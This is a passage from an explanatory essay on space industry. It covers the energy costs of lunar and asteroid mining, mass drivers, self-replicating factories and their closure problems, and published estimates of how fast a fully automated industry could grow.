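| Concentrated sunlight | About 32,000 | Test with 3 grams |

Making metals takes a similar amount of energy. *Autonomous Robot Swarms for Off-World Construction and Resource Mining* (2019) models a lunar base that makes 100 tons each of titanium, steel and aluminium a day, and its figures imply about 26 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At that rate, making 14 million tonnes of metal a year would take about 42 gigawatts of continuous power, or 42,000 times Blue Origin's megawatt.

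### Working without air, water or much gravity

Ordinary mining and smelting depend on things that are readily available on Earth, such as water and air. Copper mines grind ore in water and float the valuable grains off on bubbles. Blast furnaces blow hot air through burning coke, and molten iron sinks below the lighter slag. Lunar plants would have to sort dry grains with magnets or electric fields, heat them with electricity or sunlight, and capture any gases to be reused.

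Low gravity slows anything that has to sink or float. A droplet of metal settles through a melt six times more slowly on the Moon than on Earth, and bubbles stay on electrodes for longer. In *Predicting the efficiency of oxygen-evolving electrolysis on the Moon and Mars*, Lomax, Just and colleagues (2022) found that their water-splitting apparatus produced about 11 percent less oxygen in lunar gravity. That loss is manageable, but Blue Origin has had to rely on computer simulations to predict how its own reactor would behave. A smelter on a small asteroid would have to spin, because hardly anything would settle there otherwise.

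The Moon's natural vacuum helps with some manufacturing jobs, such as coating solar cells with thin films, for which factories on Earth need expensive vacuum pumps.

### How much anyone has produced

MOXIE, a toaster-sized instrument on the Perseverance rover, is the only machine that has made oxygen on another world. It compressed Martian air, which is about 95 percent carbon dioxide, heated it to 800 °C and split off oxygen with an electric current. In 16 runs between 2021 and 2023 it made 122 grams, at up to 12 grams an hour. This process won't work on the Moon, which has no air, but MOXIE showed that a chemical plant can survive a landing and then start and stop for two years.

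In July 2025 a team reported using concentrated light to release water from real lunar soil brought back by China's Chang'e-5 mission (Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025*, 2026).

Asteroid missions have returned even less material per dollar than MOXIE produced. Japan's Hayabusa2 cost roughly $260 million and returned 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu, at nearly $50 million a gram. OSIRIS-REx returned 122 grams from the asteroid Bennu, at about $10 million a gram. Scientists designed both missions to study asteroids, so these figures are a poor guide to what mining would cost.

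The reactor from the Kennedy test would make about 600 kilograms of oxygen a year if it ran continuously. The plant that Leger and colleagues modelled makes 100 tonnes a year, about two orders of magnitude more, which is an ordinary step from a pilot plant to a commercial one. Fourteen million tonnes of hardware a year is more than seven orders of magnitude above the test reactor's output. A million tonnes of asteroid material is about ten orders of magnitude more than all that has been returned so far.

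Industries have grown that much before, though not quickly. The world made about 15 tonnes of aluminium in 1885 and now makes more than 70 million tonnes a year, an increase of between six and seven orders of magnitude in about 140 years.

### The Moon or an asteroid first?

| | Moon | Near-Earth asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-v from low Earth orbit | About 5.9 km/s | About 4 to 6 km/s for the easiest targets |
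| Delta-v to leave | 2.4 km/s | Often under 1 km/s |
| One-way signal delay | 1.3 seconds | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| Gravity | One-sixth of the Earth's | Often under a hundred-thousandth |
| Sunlight | Two weeks on and two off, except on polar ridges | Nearly constant for a collector floating alongside |
| Launch windows | Every month at least | Often years apart |
| Journey | Days | Months to years |

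The asteroid's big advantage is that cargo can leave almost for free. Its launch windows are a serious drawback. If an asteroid takes P years to go round the Sun, and P is more than one, the Earth catches up with it at regular intervals:

years between close alignments = P ÷ (P − 1)

The asteroid Bennu orbits the Sun in about 1.2 years, so it lines up with the Earth every six years. An asteroid with a year of 1.05 Earth years would be easier to reach, since its orbit is more like the Earth's, but the wait between alignments would be 21 years. A lunar factory, by contrast, could get a missing spare part from the Earth within weeks.

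Digging also works differently on a small asteroid, where gravity is very weak. When OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu, its arm sank about half a metre into the loose rubble with very little resistance. A digger there would have to anchor itself or wrap the whole asteroid in a bag.

The Moon is probably the better first site, mainly because operators on Earth can help with repairs almost at once. Asteroids would make more sense later, as a source of elements that are scarce on the Moon. Bennu's samples contain about 4.5 percent carbon, some 360 times as much as average lunar soil, and about 30 times as much nitrogen. Crawford points out that the Moon is a much richer source of aluminium and titanium.

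### Throwing cargo off the Moon

Along a mass driver's track, electromagnetic coils switch on in sequence and pull a carrier forward. At the end the carrier releases its cargo and brakes, so it can go round again. The least energy that can send a kilogram away from the Moon is:

½ × (2,380 m/s)² ≈ 2.8 million joules, or about 0.8 kilowatt-hours

Leaving the Earth takes 22 times as much energy per kilogram as leaving the Moon. In the robot-swarm model, refining the metals uses about eight times as much energy as launching the base's products from the Moon, so launch would be a minor part of a lunar factory's electricity use.

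TechSpot reports that satellites would have to withstand 10,000 g or more, or at least 10,000 times the Earth's gravity. That is true only if the track is very short, because the length needed is the square of the speed divided by twice the acceleration. Reaching the Moon's escape speed takes 29 metres of track at 10,000 g and 2.9 kilometres at 100 g, which would put much less strain on a satellite.

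Doubling the length of the track also halves the power needed during the shot, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021). *Minimal mass design of a tensegrity tower for lunar electromagnetic launching* (2021) describes an 83-metre launcher weighing 112 tonnes that would throw 1,500 kilograms at 2,200 metres per second. The push would last only 0.07 seconds, so the cargo would absorb about 50 gigawatts. No lunar power plant could supply that directly, so the launcher would have to store energy beforehand. With 250 square metres of solar panels, each shot would take 170 hours to charge, which allows about two shots per lunar day, or less than 40 tonnes a year. Launching 14 million tonnes a year at the same efficiency would need about three gigawatts.

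*Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement* (2020) objects that the capacitors for storing energy would be a major expense, that the track can fire in only one direction, and that a single fault could stop all exports. An error of one centimetre per second at launch would also put the cargo more than two kilometres off course after three days, so either the cargo needs small thrusters or the catcher must be very large. Cargo meant for lunar orbit needs an engine in any case, because without one its orbit would bring it back to the surface.

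Gerard O'Neill's team built a prototype in 1976 that accelerated its carrier at 33 g, and a later version reached 1,800 g by 1980, according to *Infrastructure mass on the moon*, a blog post by Green Launch, which sells a rival launcher. The US Navy now launches aircraft with electromagnetic catapults, but these deliver at most about 122 million joules, a thirtieth of the kinetic energy the 1,500-kilogram lunar cargo would have at launch. A think-tank report described in cislunarspace.cn's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026) estimates that a commercial lunar mass driver could be ready by the mid-2030s with enough funding. The date isn't absurd, since the physics is well understood, but it also assumes that a factory on the Moon will be producing cargo to launch by then.

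### Is it ore?

An element can be abundant without being worth extracting. On Earth, hot water dissolved metals from large volumes of rock and deposited them in concentrated veins, and living things helped form other deposits. Neither process happened on the Moon. The essay *How to build a lunar mass driver* points out that on Earth, a tonne of basalt, which resembles the rock of the lunar maria, contains about $1,300 worth of metals but sells for $20 as gravel, because separating the metals takes too much energy.

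Ore is rock that can be mined at a profit, so what counts as ore depends on the cost of mining it. A century ago, copper miners typically worked rock with about 2 percent copper. Today's miners work rock with about 0.6 percent and produce many times more copper, because their machines got better and cheaper. If robots supply the labour and sunlight supplies the power, much poorer rock could become worth mining. The Moon may also have better deposits than anyone has found, since heavy minerals can sink and collect in layers as molten rock cools.

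This reply works well for iron, aluminium and silicon, which make up a large part of the regolith. It is weaker for copper. At ten parts per million, getting a kilogram of copper requires melting 100 tonnes of regolith, which takes about 60,000 kilowatt-hours. Even at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an ordinary price on Earth, that energy would cost $3,000. Starship might eventually land a kilogram for as little as $1,450, so importing copper could well be cheaper. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost $600, making lunar copper much cheaper than imported copper. A plant already melting regolith for iron could produce copper for even less, because the copper would come out with the iron.

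Even if energy is cheap, a plant that handles 400 kilograms of regolith for each kilogram of product needs far more diggers, conveyors and furnaces than one that handles six. To grow, a lunar industry would have to build that extra equipment as well.

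## Could a factory in space build a copy of itself?

A lunar industry that built its own diggers and furnaces would need machine tools to make them, and other machine tools to make those. A factory that could make and assemble every part of another factory like itself would be self-replicating. Sceptics have often argued that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. They point out that no number of cars could build the assembly line that makes them.

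### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann's answer was a machine with three parts. The constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies, the copier duplicates descriptions without acting on them, and the controller controls when the other two start. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the process, the copier first makes two copies of a description of the whole machine. The constructor then builds the new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

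Without the copier, a constructor that received its own description would build a second constructor but wouldn't copy the description. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that the second constructor couldn't reproduce until somebody gave it a description.

Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, compares the constructor to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and the description to DNA and RNA. A cell uses its genes to make proteins and also copies the genes for its offspring. Some bacteria copy themselves this way in about 20 minutes, so the laws of physics allow self-replication.

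Bacteria copy themselves, but they are a poor guide to whether a metal factory could. Ribosomes make nearly all of a cell's working parts by one process, stringing together 20 kinds of amino acid into chains that mostly fold themselves into shape. The parts then drift through water until they meet. A factory needs several processes to make its parts, including casting, grinding, wiring and etching, and it also has to pick up each part and fit it into place.

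Industry on Earth is a closer precedent because it makes all its own machines, but it spans the planet and relies on billions of people. NASA's 1980 study concluded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, and this is still unknown.

### Closure

Closure is the share of what a factory needs to copy itself that it can supply. Engineers can measure it by mass, by kinds of part or by information (instructions and control), and the results can differ widely. A robot that needed only its chips from Earth might have 99.9 percent mass closure and still not work without them. A lunar plant that made all its own parts but relied on Earth for every decision would have full mass and parts closure but hardly any information closure.

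Mass closure determines how much factory each shipment can support. If closure is 90 percent, every tonne of factory contains 100 kilograms of imports, so one imported tonne is enough for ten tonnes of factory:

tonnes of factory per tonne shipped = 1 ÷ (1 − closure)

| Mass closure | Tonnes of factory per tonne shipped |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 96% | 25 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

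The last few percent of closure therefore matter most. Raising closure from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the value of each shipment by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90 percent does.

A factory that stopped growing would still need imports, because its machines would wear out. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) assumes that industrial equipment in a settlement would last about 20 years. At that rate, a 100,000-tonne factory would have to replace 5,000 tonnes a year to stay the same size. At 90 percent closure, 500 tonnes of that would come from Earth.

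Parts closure has its own arithmetic. Making a new kind of part may require a new tool, which contains further new kinds of part. NASA's study observes that the list ends only if each kind of part adds, on average, fewer than one other. If that average is m:

final number of kinds of part = starting number ÷ (1 − m)

A list of 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5, to 10,000 if m is 0.9, and without limit if m is 1. Designers can keep m low by using machines that each make many kinds of part, which is why 3D printers appear in most recent proposals.

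### Three designs

NASA's study, Metzger and colleagues' plan and Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, all give enough numbers to compare.

| | NASA | Metzger and colleagues | Borgue and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent from Earth | 100 tonnes | 12 tonnes, or 41 for faster growth | Under 100 kg, plus stored parts for the copies |
| Result | A second 100 tonnes, then repeated doubling | 156 tonnes, or up to 40,000 | One small probe per set of stored parts |
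| Time | A year to set up and a year per copy | About 20 years | Not estimated |
| Closure | 90 to 100% | Rises to 100% | 70% |
| Main imports | Perhaps chips, bearings and instruments | Electronics, until the last generation | Chips, solar cells, lasers and wiring |

NASA's seed factory would unfold on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across, with a roof of solar cells. Robots would pave the ground with melted rock and dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the edge. Inside, one section would extract chemicals, another would make parts and a third would assemble them.

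The NASA team chose trial values of 100 tonnes for the factory's mass and one year for it to copy itself. It then estimated the mass of the equipment at between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is consistent with the trial value. But the estimate allows only about three tonnes for equipment to make electronics, and a single machine that prints today's most advanced chips weighs around 150 tonnes. NASA called its figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

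The study's calculation of how much soil the factory would need has held up better. For each element:

kg of soil per kg of factory = share of the element in the factory ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

A factory that is 0.1 percent copper would need about 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory if the soil contains 14 parts per million of copper and the plant recovers 93 percent of it. The same soil can also supply the other elements, so the total depends on whichever element requires the most soil. A factory containing the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while one redesigned around 18 elements would need 45. With either mix, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for 90 percent closure.

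Metzger and colleagues start with a set of machines, about 7.7 tonnes in all, that is too small to copy itself. It uses poor alloys to make a second set, which is 2.5 times as heavy and less efficient. Later sets improve, and the share of their electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 percent in the third set to 95 percent in the fourth, 99 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the sixth.

Those percentages are targets that Metzger and colleagues entered into a spreadsheet, so the model can't show that anyone could meet them, but it does show how much they matter. Electronics make up about 5 percent of the first set's mass. If lunar factories could make everything else, each imported tonne of electronics would support 20 tonnes of industry. Making 90 percent of the electronics locally would raise that to about 200 tonnes.

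The plan is also sensitive to its engineering assumptions. If less sunlight limits the machines to working 40 percent of each month instead of 70, growth falls more than tenfold. If robots assemble machines three times more slowly, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes, or the plan takes six to eight years longer. At the speed of the 3D printers on sale in 2012, each generation could take ten years. Some industrial metal printers are now many times faster, but they weigh many tonnes, and growth depends on a printer's speed relative to its mass. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which seems sensible.

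Perhaps the best proposal is for lunar industry to copy itself as a whole, rather than for each factory to do so. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few sites supply the Earth. The industry would still reach full closure, but it would need only one set of its heaviest and most delicate equipment.

Borgue and Hein ask how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with technology that was available or close in 2020. Their probe would scoop up asteroid material, mix metal powder with a binder and print frames, brackets and antennas. It would carry all the electronics from Earth and stop copying itself when the stored parts ran out. Because the copying equipment adds mass, these probes would cost less to launch than ordinary ones only after about 17 copies. If the probe could make 75 percent of itself, the number would fall to seven, and at 90 percent to four. Cheaper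 rockets wouldn't change these numbers, since they would lower both launch costs by the same proportion, but they would reduce the money saved.

### Chips

Chips would be the hardest component for the factory to make. Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines, estimated in 2016 that a modern chip plant cost about $10 billion and used around 30 different physical and chemical processes, with a large stock of reagents. Ellery judged such a plant "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. The plant's machines also need their own supply chains. The most advanced chip printer has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only one company makes.

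Ellery would replace modern chips with electromagnetic relays or vacuum tubes, which need only metal, glass and a vacuum. That would work for simple control circuits. But ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s with about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tonnes and did only about 5,000 additions a second. A factory controlled by vacuum tubes could not run any modern AI, and it's hard to see how it would manage without one.

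Larger, simpler chips are a better compromise. In 1989, chipmakers could print features one micrometre wide and put about 1.2 million transistors on a chip. That is plenty for running a motor or a valve, but far too little for AI. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs about 70 times faster than a 1989 chip, so matching its switching capacity would take more than four million 1989 chips, together drawing over ten megawatts.

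The obvious approach is to make coarse chips on the Moon and import the fine ones. Engineers call such imports "vitamins", because a factory needs them in small amounts and can't make them. If a 150-kilogram robot needed 100 grams of imported chips, one tonne of chips would equip 10,000 robots. Even at the higher Starship price calculated earlier, about $10,450 a kilogram, landing the chips would add only about $1,000 to the cost of each robot.

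Designers can also reduce the number of machines that need chips. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes robots that copy themselves and also make simpler "helpers", many of them mechanical devices that follow fixed routines. Four robots would take a supply of microprocessors to an asteroid and build thousands more robots there, and together they would finish the shell of a space station in about a decade, according to Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements*.

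Importing chips would make a large space industry far easier to build, but it would leave the industry dependent on Earth, and whoever controlled the chip supply could stop the industry's growth.

### Bearings, acids and faulty parts

The balls in a good ball bearing must be round to within about a tenth of a micrometre. The desktop 3D printer that Ellery cites lays down material in layers a thousand times thicker than that. A factory that made its own ball bearings would therefore need grinding and polishing machines, hard abrasives, and instruments precise enough to check the balls. It could use plain metal sleeves in many places, though with more friction and wear, and import ball bearings for the rest. NASA's study lists ball bearings as "vitamins", or parts to be imported, alongside chips and precision instruments.

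Chemical processing limits how small a seed factory can be. NASA's design dissolves soil in hydrofluoric acid and has separate units for making sulphuric acid, nitric acid and Freon. The smallest practical acid plant would weigh about a tonne, so halving the seed's mass wouldn't halve the plant's. The study found that many systems in its 100-tonne seed were already near their minimum practical size.

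Quality control is easy to leave out of a mass budget. If a machine has 10,000 parts and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that they all work is only about 37 percent. Inspection that caught 99 percent of faults would raise that chance to 99 percent, but the factory would then also have to copy the cameras, gauges and test rigs. Rejected parts also waste energy. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calculates that raising the share of usable output from 80 to 95 percent would cut the electricity needed per kilogram of usable product by about 16 percent.

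### What better AI would change

NASA's team estimated that a complete description of its seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card weighing less than a gram. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to do when a casting cracks or a pump overheats. In 2020, Borgue and Hein named AI as the main limit on larger self-replicating systems.

AI has improved a great deal since then, and it could help with more than repairs. Closure is a hard design problem because each machine added to fill a gap may create new gaps. NASA's team drew up a procedure for working through the gaps one at a time, but admitted that it was cumbersome. AI systems could compare thousands of factory designs, swap scarce materials for common ones and check each design's mass and energy budgets. They could also replace the growing workforce of remote operators that Metzger and colleagues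 expect to need on Earth.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, doubts that language models suit this work, because they learn from text and not from moving through the world. Ellery prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols tied to what a machine senses. The objection has some force against models trained only on text, but developers now also train AI on camera images and robot movements. People can test in a workshop on Earth whether that training is enough for unplanned repairs.

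Even excellent AI would have to wait for experiments. A silicon wafer takes about three months to go through an advanced chip plant. If a lunar chip line needed 20 rounds of changes and each took that long, it would take five years to get working, however quickly the AI analysed the results. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments and trying many variations at once, and making chips with larger features would shorten each round because they go through fewer steps. Wear tests are harder to speed up. Engineers can age a bearing by running it hotter and faster than normal, but they have to guess how well that imitates ten years of lunar dust.

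Most of this testing could take place on Earth, in vacuum chambers with imitation regolith. Nobody has built a fully self-replicating factory even here, where air, water and spare parts are easy to get. That is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because companies on Earth have little reason to build one when buying bearings is far cheaper than building a bearing factory. But it means there is no working design to adapt for the Moon.

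### How far machines have come

Von Neumann noticed that self-replication becomes trivial if the supplied parts are complicated enough. A robot that completes another robot by inserting a fuse has technically made a copy of itself. NASA's study therefore proposed a demonstration in four stages, with cruder supplies in the last two.

| Stage | What the machine receives | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
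| A | Finished parts for a copy | Small modular robots have done it |
| B | More parts, for copies and useful products | Robot factories, with people's help |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Printers that make some of their own parts |
| D | Soil and rock | Nothing |

The study also asked for a "fertility test", in which the copy must make a copy of its own.

In 2005 researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four motorised cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. They supplied the cubes, each of which already contained a motor and a chip, so the robot's mass closure was zero. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to make robots and can leave parts of its factory unattended for weeks, but it buys chips and raw materials, and people maintain the plant.

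RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, gets further in one respect, because it makes its own plastic parts from raw plastic. But it can't make its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and a person has to assemble the copy.

Ellery has concentrated on the motor, because lathes, drills, pumps, diggers and printers are largely arrangements of motors. The first prototype used alloy wires that contract when heated, but its printed plastic parts were rough enough to cause serious friction. A metal version worked, but only at about one turn a second, because the wires had to cool between strokes. They would cool even more slowly in a vacuum. Ellery then turned to an ordinary electric motor and printed the steel layers of its core. The struts joining the layers would let stray currents flow and waste power, and the coils still had to be wound separately. As of 2016 the team had not printed a complete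 motor or the circuits to control one.

These results put machines early in stage C. Stage D also requires the mining and smelting that engineers have so far tested only in small pieces.

### Would copying errors build up?

A factory could copy its description perfectly and still make each copy slightly worse, because worn or inaccurate machines make inaccurate parts. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that this could eventually stop a line of self-replicating spacecraft. In Kowald's illustration, each copy loses 5 percent of its function and copying stops when function falls to 10 percent of the original:

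function after n generations = 0.95ⁿ

The line of copies ends after 45 generations. That would still be enough for most plans within the Solar System, since 20 doublings turn 100 tonnes into 100 million tonnes. After those 20 doublings, each machine would retain 36 percent of its original function, and copying would take more than three times as long as at the start.

A fixed loss per generation is also a pessimistic assumption. Kowald points out that errors in living cells can either run away or settle down, depending on how accurate the ribosomes are. A simple version of this is:

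next error = new error + k × previous error

Here k is the fraction of a machine's inaccuracy that passes to the copies it builds. If each generation adds one micrometre of new error, the total error levels off at two micrometres when k is 0.5, but grows without limit when k is 1 or more.

Engineers can keep k small because a copy doesn't have to get its precision from the factory that built it. Toolmakers have long made flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy, by rubbing three rough plates together in pairs. Two plates could fit each other as a dome and a hollow, but all three can fit one another only if they are flat. A factory can also measure length against the wavelength of laser light, which is the same for every copy. In a 2025 paper, Ellery argues more generally that measurement and calibration can preserve accuracy over many generations.

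Errors in the description are easier to prevent. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) suggests that a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, could stop any altered copy from starting. With a 256-bit checksum, about one accidental change in 10^77 would go undetected. Wiley also notes that computer memory rewrites its contents many times a second with a negligible rate of uncorrected errors.

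Kowald accepts that good engineering could avoid the decline but expects designers not to bother, because extra precision makes a machine heavier and slower to copy, and people with finite lives care little about the hundredth generation. That might be true of a probe whose descendants will reach distant stars long after its makers are dead, but the owner of a lunar factory would see the faults within a few years and could send up better gauges.

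## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

A self-replicating factory takes time to copy itself. NASA's study assumed a year per copy, and the growth in Metzger and colleagues' plan works out at one doubling every two to five years. Both figures are for machines that nobody has built, whereas governments keep detailed records of what goes into existing industry on Earth.

Today's industry grows slowly mainly because it needs people. A company that doubled its lathes would need twice as many machinists, and it can't manufacture them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that extra factories would be little use today without staff. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Under full automation, factories could make robots and AI chips to do the work, so the workforce could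 grow as fast as the machinery.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Calculating it requires an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other, and a record of the equipment each industry needs.

Imagine an economy with two industries, steel and machine-building, that use the same kind of machine:

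- A machine in a steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year out of 10 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose there are 150 machines. If 50 of them work in the mills, they make 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the other 100 to build 100 new machines. Fifteen old ones wear out, so the stock grows by 85, or 57 percent. The general rule is:

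growth rate = 1 ÷ (machine-years of work in each new machine) − share that wears out

Each new machine takes one machine-year in the workshop and half a machine-year in the mill, so the growth rate is 1 ÷ 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.57 a year. If new machines start work at once, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.2 years.

Growth also depends on how the machines are divided among industries. With 75 machines in each industry, half the steel would go unused and growth would drop to 40 percent.

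A fully automated industry must also make its own robots. Suppose each machine needs a robot operator, and making the robot takes a tenth as much steel and workshop time as making the machine. Growth then falls to 1 ÷ 1.65 − 0.1, or about 51 percent a year. If each machine needed a human operator instead, and the number of people rose by 1 percent a year, the industry could grow by only 1 percent a year.

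### Binder's estimate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates this for 398 American industries, using government tables for 2017. It assumes full automation but no other new technology. It counts public roads, water systems and power utilities as equipment, because private industry relies on them.

Growth depends on how heavily plants are used, so there are growth rates for four levels of use. "Current" is how plants actually ran, and "full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means working around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. "Non-stop" is a theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between "emergency" and "non-stop". The table converts the growth rates into months per doubling, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

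| Months to double | Current | Full production | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and AI chips cost money | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes time to start work | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

So output could double roughly every year if the owners reinvested everything. Records from 15 other rich countries give doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years with free labour, which suggests the result isn't an artefact of the American data.

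Robots add little to the doubling time because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot working around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its price in six weeks. According to Binder's essay, even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. The original calculation doesn't really support that, because at current levels of use the increase lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25.

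Running out of fuel matters more than running out of metal ores. If the economy became five times larger, copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per tonne, but mining is a small part of the total. Oil would run out before the economy grew that much. The table assumes only that fossil fuels become more expensive to extract. Replacing them, at projected 2030 costs, would raise the emergency doubling time from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, excluding any construction delays. The one-year figure therefore applies to an economy that burns a lot of coal and gas, and Binder accepts that a clean economy would take closer to two years to double.

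Construction delays matter more when growth is fast. In an economy that doubles every year, materials tied up in a two-year project could have quadrupled if used elsewhere. The table is based on assumed delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. These assumptions are optimistic but not absurd, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

Consumption has the largest effect on the growth rate, and it depends more on choice than on engineering. Binder estimates that industry would double in 20 months if half of output were reinvested. Rivalry might push owners to reinvest more, because a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, have about twice as much industry as a rival that started with the same amount and reinvested half.

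These rates also apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery's share of output would have to rise from about 1 percent to 17 percent. Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

In a later calculation, Binder lets production methods change and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Automated plants could do without offices, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to methods from as far back as 1947, when American factories used more labour and less machinery. Binder is confident about removing the offices but much less confident about the other changes.

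### Could it double in weeks?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, goes further. The paper, which its authors call a rough research note, describes three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching through cameras and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. This stage needs very capable AI but no new machines.

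In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. The paper's appendix uses two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, though it gives "a few years" in one place. One method compares the value that American manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its equipment, much as Binder does in more detail. This stage needs robots with human dexterity, which nobody has built yet.

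The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on an atomic scale. Forethought suggests that industry could then double in days or weeks, because small things reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But these animals eat food that other organisms have already made. A whole economy also has to refine metal and build power stations, so the animals are weak evidence of how fast it could grow.

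A second argument for such speeds extends past trends in manufacturing costs. Costs tend to fall as companies make more of a product, and the paper expects the robots' growth rate to double with every one to five doublings of their number. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 10^14 robots, a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025. By the time there were that many robots, the doubling time would have shrunk to a few days on the most cautious assumption. On the most aggressive, it would be less than a second, which suggests that the trend can't hold over such a range. The paper acknowledges that factories and other equipment may also improve more slowly than robots.

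Energy payback time sets a firmer limit on growth. It is the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it, and an economy's yearly growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time in years. Binder calculates that if American industry ran on today's solar panels, the payback time would be about 1.6 years, counting energy used throughout the supply chain. The economy therefore couldn't double in less than about 13 months.

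Much lighter solar panels would recover the energy used to make them sooner. Binder sketches a panel made of thin plastic film and designed to last only a year. A complete system, with iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would recover the energy used to make it in about ten days. When factories and delays are included, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. Known physics therefore doesn't rule out doubling in weeks, but the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, so their production could easily take longer to double.

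### Objections

Some tasks may prove hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. That is a little over four doublings, and by then AI might have learned the remaining task. This works only if the freed workers can learn the task and get to where it is done. On the Moon there would be no freed workers, so people on Earth would have to do the task by steering machines remotely.

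Chips are a harder case because their factories often take three years or more to go from groundbreaking to full output. With a three-year build time, a chip industry that doubled annually would always need seven times its working capacity under construction. In a later calculation, Binder gives chip plants their own longer delay and still finds little change in the overall rate, but assumes that AI and robots cut building times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated.

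Governments could also forbid the growth. Binder argues that a ban would have to hold everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer, and "someone would say yes". Rules do sometimes hold back profitable-looking industries worldwide. Binder notes that nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by 2025, and blames unfinished international rules more than technology. But the reward for defying a ban on robot factories would be far greater, so that ban would probably be harder to maintain.

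Most economists expect much slower growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them about a scenario in which AI advances rapidly and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. They gave this scenario a 14 percent chance of being the best match for 2030. If it happened, the median economist expected American growth of 3.3 percent a year in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. AI experts expected 5.3 percent in 2050. At 3.5 percent, output takes 20 years to double.

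Binder says that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. That doesn't explain the survey results, because the economists were told to assume something close to full automation. Part of the gap may arise because Binder counts physical output, while the economists forecast gross domestic product, which values goods at their prices. If machines became very cheap, their number could soar while their share of GDP stayed modest. Economists may also expect owners to adopt robots slowly even when the robots work. Neither explanation seems enough to account for a forecast of 3.5 percent in 2050, so either the economists are underrating machines that build machines or the input-output tables leave out something important.

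A von Neumann growth rate is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. A commenter who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum said that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

### What carries over to space

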